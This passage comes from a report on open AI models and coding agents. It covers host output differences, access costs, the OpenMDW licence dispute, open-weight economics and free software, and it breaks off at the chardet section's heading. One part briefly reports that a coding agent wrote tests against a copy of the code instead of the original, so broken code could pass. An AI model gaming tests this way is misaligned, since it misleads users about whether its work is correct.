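A different pattern of answers is not necessarily worse, and how far a host's output differed from the reference had little relation to its scores on hard science questions. Results on long coding tasks were more concerning. On DigitalOcean, the host whose output sometimes differed most from the reference, the model passed 82.6% of the tasks that needed the least output but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. Some of that drop must come from longer tasks being harder on any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean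 and the comparison service did not grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues treat a link between differing output and worse results on long tasks as a possibility to investigate.

Customers can at least catch some forms of cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses only the returned text to detect a host that secretly takes a tenth of its answers from another model. In 13 of 16 trials with substitute models, the test would catch this at least 69% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest hosts no more than 6.9% of the time, even though those hosts ran the models in many different ways.

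*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts' list prices for a model tended to stay close together, while their speed, maximum text length and handling of errors differed much more. Choosing a host for each request cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and nearly doubled the speed of DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with going directly to the maker. Li and colleagues work for a company that provides this kind of routing, and they did not check whether the cheaper or faster answers were equally good. A programmer can check this on a small scale by sending each host the same twenty tasks, comparing the results, and repeating the test every few weeks.

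### The cost of learning to program with AI

Even a small cost can stop someone from learning to program. In *Programming used to be free* (2026), purplesyringa recalls learning as a child in the early 2010s, first on a decades-old computer and later on an outdated Windows XP machine, using free tools and websites. Around 1990, a professional compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, could cost $1,000. The free software movement removed that cost by giving away compilers and operating systems. purplesyringa fears that AI tools are bringing it back, because strong models cost money to rent and need expensive hardware to run. An old computer can still compile programs, though more slowly, but it may not be able to run a useful model.

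Subscription prices support the argument. At the American price of $20 a month, a plan takes 0.4% of a $5,000 monthly income, but 10% of the $200 a month that many households in poorer countries live on. The $3,600 computer in the earlier example would cost such a household 18 months' income. Access also depends on location, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or China.

Free access helps some of these people, but the conditions often exclude the child purplesyringa has in mind.

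| Free route | Who can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier of a chatbot | People in supported countries | Low limits, sometimes with a switch to another model |
| GitHub Copilot for students | Students | GitHub chooses the model |
| GitHub Copilot Pro for teachers and maintainers | Verified teachers and maintainers of popular open source projects | A beginner's project is unlikely to qualify |
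| CUNY AI Lab | Approved CUNY staff, students and classes | A monthly spending limit, and class access ends with the course |

purplesyringa had no way to submit documents for a student plan, and a free trial would have ended long before the learning did. Someone who maintains a popular project has, by definition, already learned to program. Universities can negotiate for their own students. California State University told AI companies that they would add to the digital divide if they left its students behind, according to an interview in The LA Local. Nobody negotiates on behalf of a twelve-year-old working alone.

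The free tier is therefore the most useful of these options for a child. It may well be enough for explaining an error message or correcting a short program, but a coding agent would soon reach the limit.

Paying by the token is much cheaper than a subscription for light use. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article spent about $3.50 on 20 hours of programming with DeepSeek V4, or less than 18 cents an hour. Many households that could not afford $20 a month could afford that. But someone still needs a bank card and has to agree to use it, and purplesyringa writes that the difference between $0 and $1 was the difference between "possible" and "unachievable".

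The best reply is that the price of any given ability keeps falling. Willison thinks the 17 GB Qwen model would have been competitive with the best closed models a year earlier. In September 2026 he tried another company's 27-billion-weight model compressed to 5.95 GB, less than two bits per weight, and got about 20 tokens a second on a recent Mac. If the compressed model keeps enough of its ability to be useful, a computer with 16 GB of memory could be enough to run it. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* cites a July 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, so new abilities do not stay exclusive to paying customers for long.

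Falling prices help learners more than professionals. Employers may expect the newest tools, so someone who can afford only last year's model could still be at a disadvantage in paid work. But writing a first game or website doesn't get harder each year, and a model good enough for it in 2026 will still be good enough in 2028. A small open-weight model also needs no account, bank card or proof of enrolment once somebody has downloaded it. If a child's family computer can run one, the model is free to use, like a compiler. A child with a computer as old as purplesyringa's would still have to wait for a newer machine, or learn as purplesyringa did, with free tools that still work.

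## The OpenMDW licence and the dispute over what counts as open source AI

People can run a downloaded model without its maker's help, but the maker's licence still sets out what they may lawfully do with it. On August 13, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other shared software projects, asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models (MDW stands for Model, Data and Weights).

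The OSI keeps a list of the licences it accepts as open source. Since 2024 it has also had a definition of open source AI, which applies to a whole system and requires much more than a suitable licence. A model could therefore have an approved licence and still not meet the definition.

### What OpenMDW covers

A model release may contain weights, the program that runs them, documentation and training data. *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's submission (Dolan, 2026), explains that different legal rights can apply to these parts and that existing open source licences may not grant all of them. In some countries, for example, the maker of a database has rights in it besides copyright. Academic researchers had also told the foundation that they struggled to work out which licence to use for each part.

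According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, it is not settled whether copyright applies to model weights. If it doesn't, a licence based only on copyright would have no rights to grant. OpenMDW gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users don't have to guess which of them a court would apply.

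The OpenMDW licence is about a page long. People may use, change, share and sell the materials, and if they pass any part on, they must include the licence and the original notices. It has no copyleft. *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW AI License to Open Source Initiative* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) points out that a company can therefore keep its fine-tuned weights to itself. OpenMDW puts no conditions on the model's output, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

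A publisher can release only a model's weights under OpenMDW and keep the training data and code secret, because the licence does not require a complete release.

Nvidia is the largest user, with 19 models, including some in its Cosmos and Nemotron families. Arcee AI has moved six models to the new version, Poolside uses it for Laguna S 2.1, and ByteDance and IBM have published models under version 1.0. The licence project's census, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), found 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers at the end of August. These are a small share of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, where the Open Source Initiative counts more than two million.

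### What the reviewers objected to

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews licences on a public mailing list. Its *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages from the second half of the month, most of them about OpenMDW. Much of the argument concerned a sentence under which anyone who sues somebody for patent or copyright infringement over the licensed materials loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first.

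Richard Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat, raised this within an hour of the submission. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence has a similar clause, but only a patent suit triggers it, and the person who sues loses only the patent licence. Under OpenMDW, someone who sued because a model infringed their copyright would also lose the right to use any code that came with the model under the same licence. Fontana thought the timing was sensitive for such a clause because many open source programmers believe that AI developers have misused their code in training. Another message in *For Approval* argued that approval would make the OSI appear to side against licensors in its own community.

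Kevin Fleming (2026) added that a programmer who suspects another program copies theirs can read its code to check, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Stefano Maffulli asked why anyone would keep using a model that they accuse of infringing their work, and Fleming replied that they would do so to collect evidence. A plaintiff would have to finish testing the model before suing, because the right to run it ends when the case begins.

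Dolan replied that people can still complain, negotiate and demand changes without losing anything. If they sue, he said, they lose only their own licence to that release, and they can still win damages or have the model withdrawn. The foundation thought an exception for good-faith lawsuits would be unworkable because every plaintiff claims to act in good faith. Dolan cited as a precedent an approved licence from the OCLC that ends after any intellectual property suit, though he admitted he did not know it well.

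His answer is convincing for a programmer who doesn't use the model and so has nothing to lose. It is weaker for a business that depends on the model, because the business would lose its licence on the day it sued and might wait years for a judgment. The clause therefore discourages the people with the most experience of a model from challenging it in court.

Pamela Chestek (2026), another lawyer, objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. If a court read this as a duty, every user would be in breach, because nobody can clear the rights in training data that the maker has never disclosed. A publisher facing a lawsuit could then end a customer's licence to protect itself. Dolan replied that the paragraph only assigns risk, and that Apache 2.0 uses the same words in its disclaimer. Shuji Sado (2026) had also read it that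 way, but found some merit in Chestek's concern on a second reading. The foundation's stated intention may not settle the matter, because publishers, not the foundation, would enforce the licence. Adding a sentence stating that the paragraph creates no duties would remove the doubt.

The OSI had not decided on the application when Vaughan-Nichols reported on August 27. RedMonk, writing after the thread had passed 90 messages, thought the objections might cause the application to fail. In mid-September, the Russian trade report *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) still described approval as only possible. Such reviews can be slow. ModelGo, which the OSI's board minutes call the first "serious" open source AI licence it received, was in its third revision in December 2025, and the list was still discussing a resubmission the following August.

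### The OSI's definition of open source AI

The definition, which the OSI adopted in October 2024, adapts the four freedoms of free software to AI systems. Mitchell (2024), in *OSI AI*, quotes the three things that a developer has to provide:

- the weights and other settings;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including how the developer processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

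The list does not include the data itself. Antipov explains that a developer who cannot lawfully publish some of the data may instead describe where it came from, what it contains, and how the developer selected and processed it.

Mitchell noticed that the definition calls for OSI-approved terms, which need not be open source terms, and this would leave room for a separate standard for weights and data. In an email that Dolan quotes, Fontana opposed using any looser standard for OpenMDW, because people can also apply the licence to ordinary software. The Linux Foundation had in any case submitted the licence as meeting the normal Open Source Definition.

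### Whether a description of the data is enough

Critics argue that leaving out the training data makes the term "open source AI" meaningless. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* objects that the OSI treats people as extremists for asking for what it has required of software for decades. On this view, source code is everything needed to build a program, so a model's source must include its training data.

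Suppose a model gets 90% on a programming exam, and a researcher wants to know whether the exam questions were in its training data. The researcher can search for them if the developer has released the data. The code and a description of the data show only how the developer meant to filter out exam questions, not which ones remained. Rebuilding the model without the data is harder still. If the description lists web pages collected in spring 2025, many will have changed or disappeared, and if it lists a newspaper's archive, whoever rebuilds the model has to buy access again.

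The OSI replies that requiring developers to publish all their training data would confine open source AI to a niche. Developers often have no right to republish the books, articles and private records they train on. A hospital might publish a useful model trained on patients' notes, along with all its code, but it could never publish the notes. Under the critics' rule, it could not call that model open source. The critics can answer that the hospital is free to publish the model without calling it open source.

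For now, the dispute makes little difference to the best-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the information about training data that the OSI asks for, even though critics consider that requirement too lax. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further than the OSI's definition requires by publishing a national model's weights, training code and data.

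Omissions by a few developers affect many users. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a bias or gap in one model's data can end up in thousands of products whose makers have no way to find it.

Others would rather drop the single label. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes "open spectrum AI". The G7's digital ministers take a similar view in a framework they published on June 2, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. In Antipov's summary, the framework recommends describing a model's weights, code, data and restrictions on use separately, and avoiding the word "open" on its own where a more exact term is available. A description such as "weights and inference code, no data, commercial use allowed" would tell a buyer more than a yes or no, but advertisers are unlikely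 to adopt it.

### What a small company may do under each licence

A hypothetical company of 12 people sells contract-checking software to law firms. It has 3,000 users, earns $150,000 a month, and wants to fine-tune a model on sample contracts and sell the result.

| Licence | May the company sell its product? | Main conditions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, as for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Include the licence and mark changes when passing on copies | Maker need not publish it |
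| OpenMDW-1.1, as for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | Include the licence and notices; no patent or copyright suits over the materials | Maker need not publish it |
| Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K2.6 | Yes | Display the model's name above a certain size | Maker need not publish it |
| A Creative Commons non-commercial licence | No | Non-commercial use, with credit to the maker | Maker need not publish it |
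| A permissive licence on a model published with its data | Yes | Those of the licence | Published |

With Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, the company can start work the same day. If it runs the model on its own servers and customers see only the answers, it isn't passing on copies, so it doesn't have to include the notices. It would have to include them if it gave a law firm the software to run on the firm's own machines.

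The two licences differ if the company finds that the model repeats long passages from the company's copyrighted contract templates. Under Apache 2.0, the company can sue for copyright infringement and keep using the model, whereas under OpenMDW it would have to move a product worth $150,000 a month to another model before suing.

Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the Kimi K2.6 licence requires any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.6" prominently in its product. The company's revenue is less than 1% of that threshold. If it grew by 10% every month, it would take over four years to get there, and it would then have to display the label but would not owe Moonshot any money. It still has to read the licence or pay a lawyer to do so. Fontana told TechTarget that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclearly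 drafted licences carry a legal risk that real open source licences do not.

If the model has a non-commercial licence, the company cannot use it commercially. It could ask the maker for a commercial licence, but the maker would decide whether to grant one and what to charge, much as with a closed model.

If the maker has published the data, the company can check whether it includes contracts from the countries where its customers work, and whether it contains any confidential documents. The company also has the right to retrain the model from scratch, although a firm of 12 people could hardly afford to. A university or a larger firm might retrain it and publish a corrected version, which the company could then use. For everyday work, the published data would matter much less to the company than permission to sell.

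### Why companies give away models that cost millions

RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Most companies that give their AI models away have something else to sell. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google rent out cloud computing.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. A chip maker that keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales recovers the cost once the model has led to $143 million of extra chip sales. A start-up that earns its money by hosting the model has to compete with other hosts, which can run the same weights without having paid for the training. If that competition leaves it 10 cents of each dollar, it needs $1 billion of sales to recover the cost.

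Free models can also weaken competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which force the makers of branded drugs to charge less for old products and compete on new ones. A developer may also find it easier to recruit researchers if the public can use and build on their work, though this is hard to measure.

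Economists have studied when publishing an AI model is profitable. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) summarises an economic model by Leisten, in which publishing is profitable if related services such as hosting are profitable enough and outside developers' products increase demand for those services. Xu and colleagues add the drawback that rivals can learn from an open model too. Habibi finds that the incentive to publish may fall as an AI model gets closer to the best available.

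Jamison and Yu's own model has two stages. A maker first decides how open to make a model, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. Each model *j* gets a score *D* for its appeal to developers, based on its quality, openness and running cost. Its share of developers is

share of model *j* = exp(*D*ⱼ) / (1 + the sum of exp(*D*) over all models)

The 1 stands for developers who use no model. If two models score 1 and 0, the first gets 58% of developers. If more openness raises the first model's score to 1.5, its share rises to 69%. Its maker then learns from what these developers build, which improves its next model and attracts more developers.

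Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If publishing a model costs its maker $10 million in lost sales and help to rivals, the maker gets back less than $5 million at first. To justify publishing, it must expect later gains worth more than $5 million today.

They did not observe those later gains, but set the cost of openness to fit what makers actually did, assumed that makers choose well, and attributed the rest to future gains. The result shows how large the future benefit would have to be for publishing to make sense, but a maker that published for prestige, or because a government wanted it to, would look the same in the data. Makers may also find it harder to learn from users with open weights than with a service, because someone who runs a model at home sends nothing back unless they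 publish an improved version or describe their work.

RedMonk reports that the Chinese government sees open models as a way to lead in AI by 2030 and helps to fund Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, including through an $8 billion national investment fund. Artzi cautions that outsiders can't tell how much of these companies' work depends on the state. In the United States, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for more American open models.

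### Meta's change of course and tighter licences

Meta did more than any other American company to make open weights common, starting with LLaMA in 2023. On April 8, 2026, it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights or a paper on its architecture, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Spark, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The DropTimes' *Editor's Pick* (2026) reported that Meta released the weights on August 10, but RedMonk later wrote that Meta had promised them and not yet released them.

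Other makers also became more cautious in 2026. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. According to Alderson, Alibaba increasingly offered new models first, or only, through its API. Mistral put varying conditions on commercial use. But DeepSeek made its terms more permissive, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, though it restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version.

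Alibaba and Meta both chose the freest terms for a small model and held back more of their strongest one. This fits Habibi's finding that a model close to the best can earn a lot through an API, so giving it away means losing more revenue. RedMonk also blames uncertain finances, and attributes part of American companies' reluctance to fear of distillation. Safety can be a reason too, but RedMonk thinks delays in publishing weights are now much more likely to be commercial. Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, if they published them at all.

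### Government restrictions on open models

In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed it. Google and OpenAI signed a day late. According to Mozilla, Washington debated the ban and decided against it.

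China could also restrict the same models through export controls. Controls on publishing weights would not affect copies already downloaded. If the controls did not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API, a Chinese company could sell access abroad without a licence but might need one to publish the weights. Even a simple licence application would give the company one more reason to keep its best model closed.

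### Who will pay for the next open models

Volunteers built much of the world's open source software, mainly by contributing their time. Artzi points out that training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy, which volunteers can't contribute in the same way. Users don't cover most of this expense either, since open-weight models account for a far smaller share of revenue than of use.

A maker could raise some of the money through its licence, for instance by charging companies above a certain size. But the Open Source Definition requires free redistribution and forbids discrimination against groups or fields of activity, so the OSI could not approve such a licence. The maker would have to give up the open source label.

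Chip makers and cloud companies can keep funding open models as long as those models bring them customers. They have less reason to fund an open model that competes with their own closed ones, as Google's and Alibaba's might. Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up with closed models, but if open models depend on it, as some American companies allege, customers of closed models are partly funding the open ones. Alderson fears that companies will stop publishing open models and that a few companies will then raise prices, though he also thinks better hardware might make a good enough model cheaper to train.

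Public funding doesn't depend on sales, and the Swiss consortium has shown that such funding can produce a model with its data. Keeping up with the leading companies would take far more money. China's $8 billion fund, which several developers share, would have paid for about 19 months of OpenAI's research computing at the 2024 rate. A public programme with less money could still train smaller models for languages and jobs that companies neglect. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

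## Changing existing software with a coding agent

A free software licence gives everyone the right to change a program, but few people know how to program. George London, the chief technology officer of a software company, argues in *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* (London, 2026) that coding agents can now make the changes for everyone else, so access to source code will matter more. His example is his own attempt to add one button to his phone.

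### An afternoon spent on one button

London keeps his to-do list in Sunsama, a task manager that runs on its maker's servers. He wanted to save posts from X as tasks through the iPhone's share menu, each with a useful title and a category such as health or recruiting. But Sunsama's own share button saved the link under whatever title the phone supplied and put everything in one inbox.

London asked Codex to build a better button, and the agent soon produced a design. A Shortcut, a small automation built on an iPhone, would send the post's address to a short program on a server. That program would fetch the text, have a language model write a title, and create the task in Sunsama. London thought this should take twenty minutes, but it took an afternoon.

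Sunsama had no official API, although users had been asking for one since December 2019. London could continue only because another user, Robert Niimi, had worked out how Sunsama's servers accept requests and published a program that sends them. A change at Sunsama could break that program at any time. Without an official API, London also had no key he could limit or cancel, so his program had to sign in with his own email address and password. Apple has no documented way for a program to create Shortcuts, so London had to put his together by hand while its steps kept failing with unhelpful error messages.

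The button works and he uses it regularly, but it relies on Niimi's program, a service from X for reading posts, a paid Anthropic key and a server program that London now has to maintain.

If Sunsama and the iPhone's operating system were free software, London thinks Codex could have finished in ten minutes. The agent would have found the code that runs when someone shares a link, looked up how Sunsama stores a task's title and category, and added a step that sends the post to a language model and fills in both fields. It could have done this without imitating Sunsama's apps or storing a password. His guess is plausible for writing the code, but somebody would still have to install the changed app and, if the change affected the server, run a changed server too.

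### Sunsama's official connection

Sunsama has since removed much of the difficulty without publishing its source code. Sunsama's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)* describes an official connection, based on a common standard, that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude create, search and edit tasks. Users sign in through Sunsama and can disconnect an assistant later. London would no longer need Niimi's program or a stored password, but he would still have to assemble the Shortcut.

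Sunsama decides what an assistant can do through this connection. In Vermeire's request thread, *MCP Server*, a freelancer asked for the time he had tracked on each task, so that an assistant could prepare his invoices. Sunsama at first supplied only the estimated times and later added the actual ones, but he still could not get a list of all the tasks for one client in one month. Sunsama's Zane Mccaig replied that the search tool might be able to offer this, and explained elsewhere in the thread that the team is very small and has to choose what to work on.

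With the source code and a copy of the program it could run, the freelancer's agent could have added the monthly list itself. The official connection still helps far more people, because nobody has to maintain a private version of Sunsama. London suggests that hosted services with much more open interfaces may be the best compromise. Access to source code therefore matters most to people with unusual needs, since a company will probably eventually meet popular requests.

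### From a right to an ability

London's argument starts from an old criticism of free software, that the freedom to study and change a program means little to people who cannot read code. Stallman writes that "anyone who knows programming" can do so, which leaves out most users. But people who can't program have always benefited from the freedom to share changed versions, which Stallman calls collective control. Someone who has never seen source code can install a version that a volunteer has translated into their language. Unless they paid a programmer, though, people who can't program could not get a change that nobody else wanted.

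Hosted software then made the source code less useful even to programmers. The GPL, the main copyleft licence, requires a company to share its changes only when it passes on copies of the program, so a company that just runs the program on its own servers can keep its changes private. The AGPL closes this gap by requiring the operator of a changed version to offer its source code to people who use it over a network. London notes that Google bans AGPL code internally.

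He argues that an agent can now exercise these freedoms for someone who cannot program. The person describes the result they want, and the agent reads and changes the code. Graham Lee also writes, in *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, that AI tools let people without a traditional programming background modify software, but he gives no figures or cases. London and the other people whose experiments with agents appear in this section can all program, so their experiments show that agents can change software, but not how often a beginner would succeed.

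Some of the best examples do not involve source code. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, describes a growing number of people who have used AI to get into devices that the makers had closed, including a guitar amplifier and Meta's Quest headset. A few developers also used AI to work out what kind of software file a Zyxel network switch accepts. Owners of the switch used to have to modify the hardware before they could install OpenWrt, a free operating system. Because of the developers' work, they can now install it from the switch's settings page in a couple of minutes, without using an agent themselves.

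The Zyxel case complicates London's conclusion that source code is becoming more valuable. Agents make it easier to change a program when you have its source code, but they also make it easier to change or replace a program when you don't. *Agentic coding and Free Software* (Verhelst, 2026) describes a working application that the programmer Wouter Verhelst built in about a week of evenings and breaks. He thinks it would have taken months of full-time work by hand. Someone who can get a simple task manager that quickly may not care whether Sunsama publishes its code. Source code saves much more work when a program is large and contains years of corrections that an agent would have to rediscover.

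### Whether a non-programmer can judge the result

A person who cannot program can check that new code puts a post about running shoes in the health category, but would find it hard to tell whether the code also sends every private note to an outside server or deletes a task when its title is empty.

Verhelst found that generated code was mostly correct about 95% of the time. If ten changes each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Automatic tests catch some mistakes, but the agent also wrote the tests. More than once it copied the code it was supposed to test and tested the copy, so the test could pass even if the original was broken.

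Verhelst's own application began to hang after a few minutes. The agent investigated the part that sends email, and found the real cause only after he pointed out that the application hung while idle. Its fix then made the application try to start hundreds of background jobs. A careful user could have reported when the application froze, but it takes some knowledge of programming to see that an agent is looking in the wrong place.

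Verhelst also found that the agent was less reliable when updating human-written code than when working on model-written code. That is a problem for London's argument, because people wrote most existing free software. However, Verhelst tried this only once or twice, and a stronger model might do better.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, asked many developers about these tools. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* reports that the developers agreed agents help most when a very experienced developer directs them. This is professional opinion rather than a measurement, and experienced developers may overrate experience, but it fits what happened to Verhelst.

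The risk depends on what the program does. A badly sorted post wastes a few seconds of its owner's time, but a fault in a network switch can let an attacker into a whole office's network. Gingerich warns that many of the recent device projects replaced the maker's software with AI-written code that people had barely reviewed. On the Zyxel switch, AI helped only with the file format, and the switch now runs software from projects that people have reviewed for decades.

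### Keeping a private change through updates

Changing a program for yourself creates your own version, called a fork. The original project continues to publish security fixes and new features, which the fork's owner has to combine with the private change. If an update rewrites the same lines, somebody has to decide what the combined code should do.

Suppose a program has an update every month, and each update has a 10% chance of clashing with a given private change. One private change then has a 72% chance of at least one clash in a year, and five would have an average of six clashes a year between them. Ignoring updates avoids the work of resolving clashes but leaves known security holes open.

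Gingerich (2026), in *Eternal November*, argues that agents have made it much easier to maintain a private change to a project. This used to take so much work that people had a strong reason to get their changes accepted into the original project. Now a fork with one user can be a reasonable choice, and Gingerich thinks free software communities should accept that. But an agent can combine two pieces of code without any visible conflict and still break something, so people face the same difficulty in judging a change every time they update.

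Contributing the change to the original project would hand much of this work to its maintainers, who may not want it. London reports that Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, now requires existing participants to vouch for new contributors because of a flood of poor AI-written code. The Software Freedom Conservancy supports projects that refuse AI-assisted contributions, and asks contributors to other projects to understand in depth what they submit, which someone who cannot read the code can hardly do.

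### Data on someone else's server

If Sunsama published its source code, London's tasks would still be on Sunsama's servers, which would still run Sunsama's version. Stallman makes the general point in *Who does that server really serve?*, writing that free programs on a server "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users."

London could run his own modified copy instead. Stallman would accept a rented server for this, because he counts a server as the user's own if the user controls its software. London would first need to get his tasks out of Sunsama in a usable form. He would then be responsible for backups, security updates and certificates, which he now pays Sunsama to handle. London says he has run his own servers before and does not recommend it. He hopes that by 2027 agents may be able to host and operate software as well as write it. Until they can, his argument applies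 most directly to programs that run on the user's own computer and keep their data there.

### The objection to a closed coding agent

A programmer who has promoted free software since 1999 spent five weeks using Claude Code to replace nearly every program on his desktop, and published the results for anyone to use. In *The agency stack*, he quotes a critic who asked how this could be liberating if he had "hard locked" himself into an expensive closed subscription. If people can change free software only with a rented closed model, their freedom to change it depends on that model's owner. The owner can raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid certain changes, even though a free licence allows changes for any purpose.

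Verhelst mentions the dependence on closed models too, but thinks it can be solved, because open models and open source coding tools already exist, though they lag somewhat. He thinks the greater threat to free software is the loss of money and developers. Companies sponsor free projects because they use them, and a company that can generate its own code has less reason to deal with a community that may not share its priorities.

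The case of Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing websites, suggests that a project can lose most of its income even while more people use it. London cites Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, who reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue about 80%, and that he had laid off three quarters of the engineers. An agent that can already use a toolkit gives its user little reason to visit the site, though these figures do not prove that AI caused the losses. If maintainers leave, each user's agent will have to fix faults that the project used to fix for everyone.

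Stallman's objection to using other people's servers predates coding agents but applies to them almost exactly. He uses the term "Service as a Software Substitute" for sending one's own work to a server that someone else controls when a program on one's own computer could in principle do it. In his example, a server that translates English into Spanish does the user's own computing, and its operator sees the text and can change how the translation works without asking. The same is true of a model that rewrites a user's program on Anthropic's servers. The GNU Project's *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues* adds that free systems should not depend on such services or encourage their use.

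The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, has been working out what freedom requires of AI itself. In a 2025 presentation, the FSF said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers in March 2026 to give users the complete model, training data, settings and source code. Most open-weight models fail this test, as do closed ones. Lee cites Apertus, which its developers trained on open data by an open process, as a model that comes much closer.

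The foundation has considered one exception, for specialised jobs that are vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. A draft quoted by FOSS Force (2025) would still call a model without its training data nonfree, but might excuse using it for such a job if its software were free and users could retrain the model or train it further. Sorting posts from X with a closed model would meet none of these conditions.

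### The reply that the finished code stays

The programmer with the new desktop acknowledges that he now depends on a closed model, but says that without Claude he would lose "velocity, not possession". Anthropic can't delete the source code from his disk or stop his text editor from running. He could go back to writing code by hand, as he did from 1978 to 2025, or use another model.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy defends this kind of compromise in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage* (2026), recalling that the first GNU developers used proprietary Unix systems and compilers to build their free system. He estimates that avoiding all proprietary tools would have taken three to five people about a decade before anyone else could benefit. In his view, the freedom of a program's many users matters more than whether its few developers use only free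 tools. The Software Freedom Conservancy likewise calls closed AI tools an "appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively speed up improvements to free software.

The comparison with compilers works only in part. A developer in the 1980s had a copy of the proprietary compiler, which kept working as long as the machine did, whereas the owner of a hosted model can withdraw it overnight. The GNU developers were also writing a free compiler to replace the proprietary one, and most people who use Claude Code are not building a free model. However, an agent produces source code that another person or agent can continue from, unlike a compiler's output, which people can barely read.

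The reply is also stronger for an experienced programmer than for the people London has in mind. Without an agent, a programmer with almost fifty years of practice would go back to working slowly, but someone who has never programmed would keep the finished program and be unable to change it, as before agents existed.

### Running, changing and understanding a program

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of dependence. The finished program usually runs without the closed agent, but developers usually depend on the agent somewhat to change the program, and possibly a lot to understand it.

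| Program | Running it | Changing it | Understanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted and closed, such as Sunsama | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Users see only what it does |
| Free, on the user's own computer, changed by hand | Depends on nobody else | Takes a programmer | Takes a programmer |
| The same, changed with a closed agent | Depends on nobody else, unless the program calls a closed model | Quick only while a provider allows it | Depends on the agent if nobody has read the code |
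| The same, changed with a downloaded open-weight model | Depends on nobody else | Nobody can withdraw the model, but it may be weaker | Depends on the model if nobody has read the code |

London's button is an exception in the first respect, because it calls a model from Anthropic every time it writes a title. If Anthropic closed his account, the button would stop working even though the code was his. He could avoid this by using a downloaded model instead, since writing titles is much easier than programming.

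A non-programmer who wants to change existing software needs a capable coding agent, but it doesn't have to be a particular one. The source files are ordinary text, so a user who loses access to Claude can give them to Codex or an open-weight model. The user's dependence would be much worse if only one company sold such agents. Having a choice of agents does not help people who cannot afford any of them, or whose computers are too weak to run an open-weight model.

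Relying on an agent to understand a program is harder to notice, because the program keeps working. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer in *Software Freedom as Civic Care* (Tang, 2026) between tools that leave a person's ability intact once they are taken away and tools that weaken it. A coding agent can be either. Verhelst had one explain part of a large program that he had never properly understood, citing the functions and line numbers. He now expects to write, without the model, a change he had wanted for years. A user who asks only for results will not gain that understanding, whether the model is closed or open.

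Good records can reduce this dependence even for someone who never reads code. The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that contributors keep their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the source code. For a private fork, a hired programmer or another company's agent could start from a short file that explains what each change is for.

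## The chardet library, rewritten with AI and released under a new licence

A coding agent can write a replacement for an existing program, and the replacement may not have to carry the old licence. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a free Python library called chardet, published a version he had rewritten with Claude in five days. He replaced its copyleft licence with a permissive one, and the library's original author objected.

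### The release and the objection

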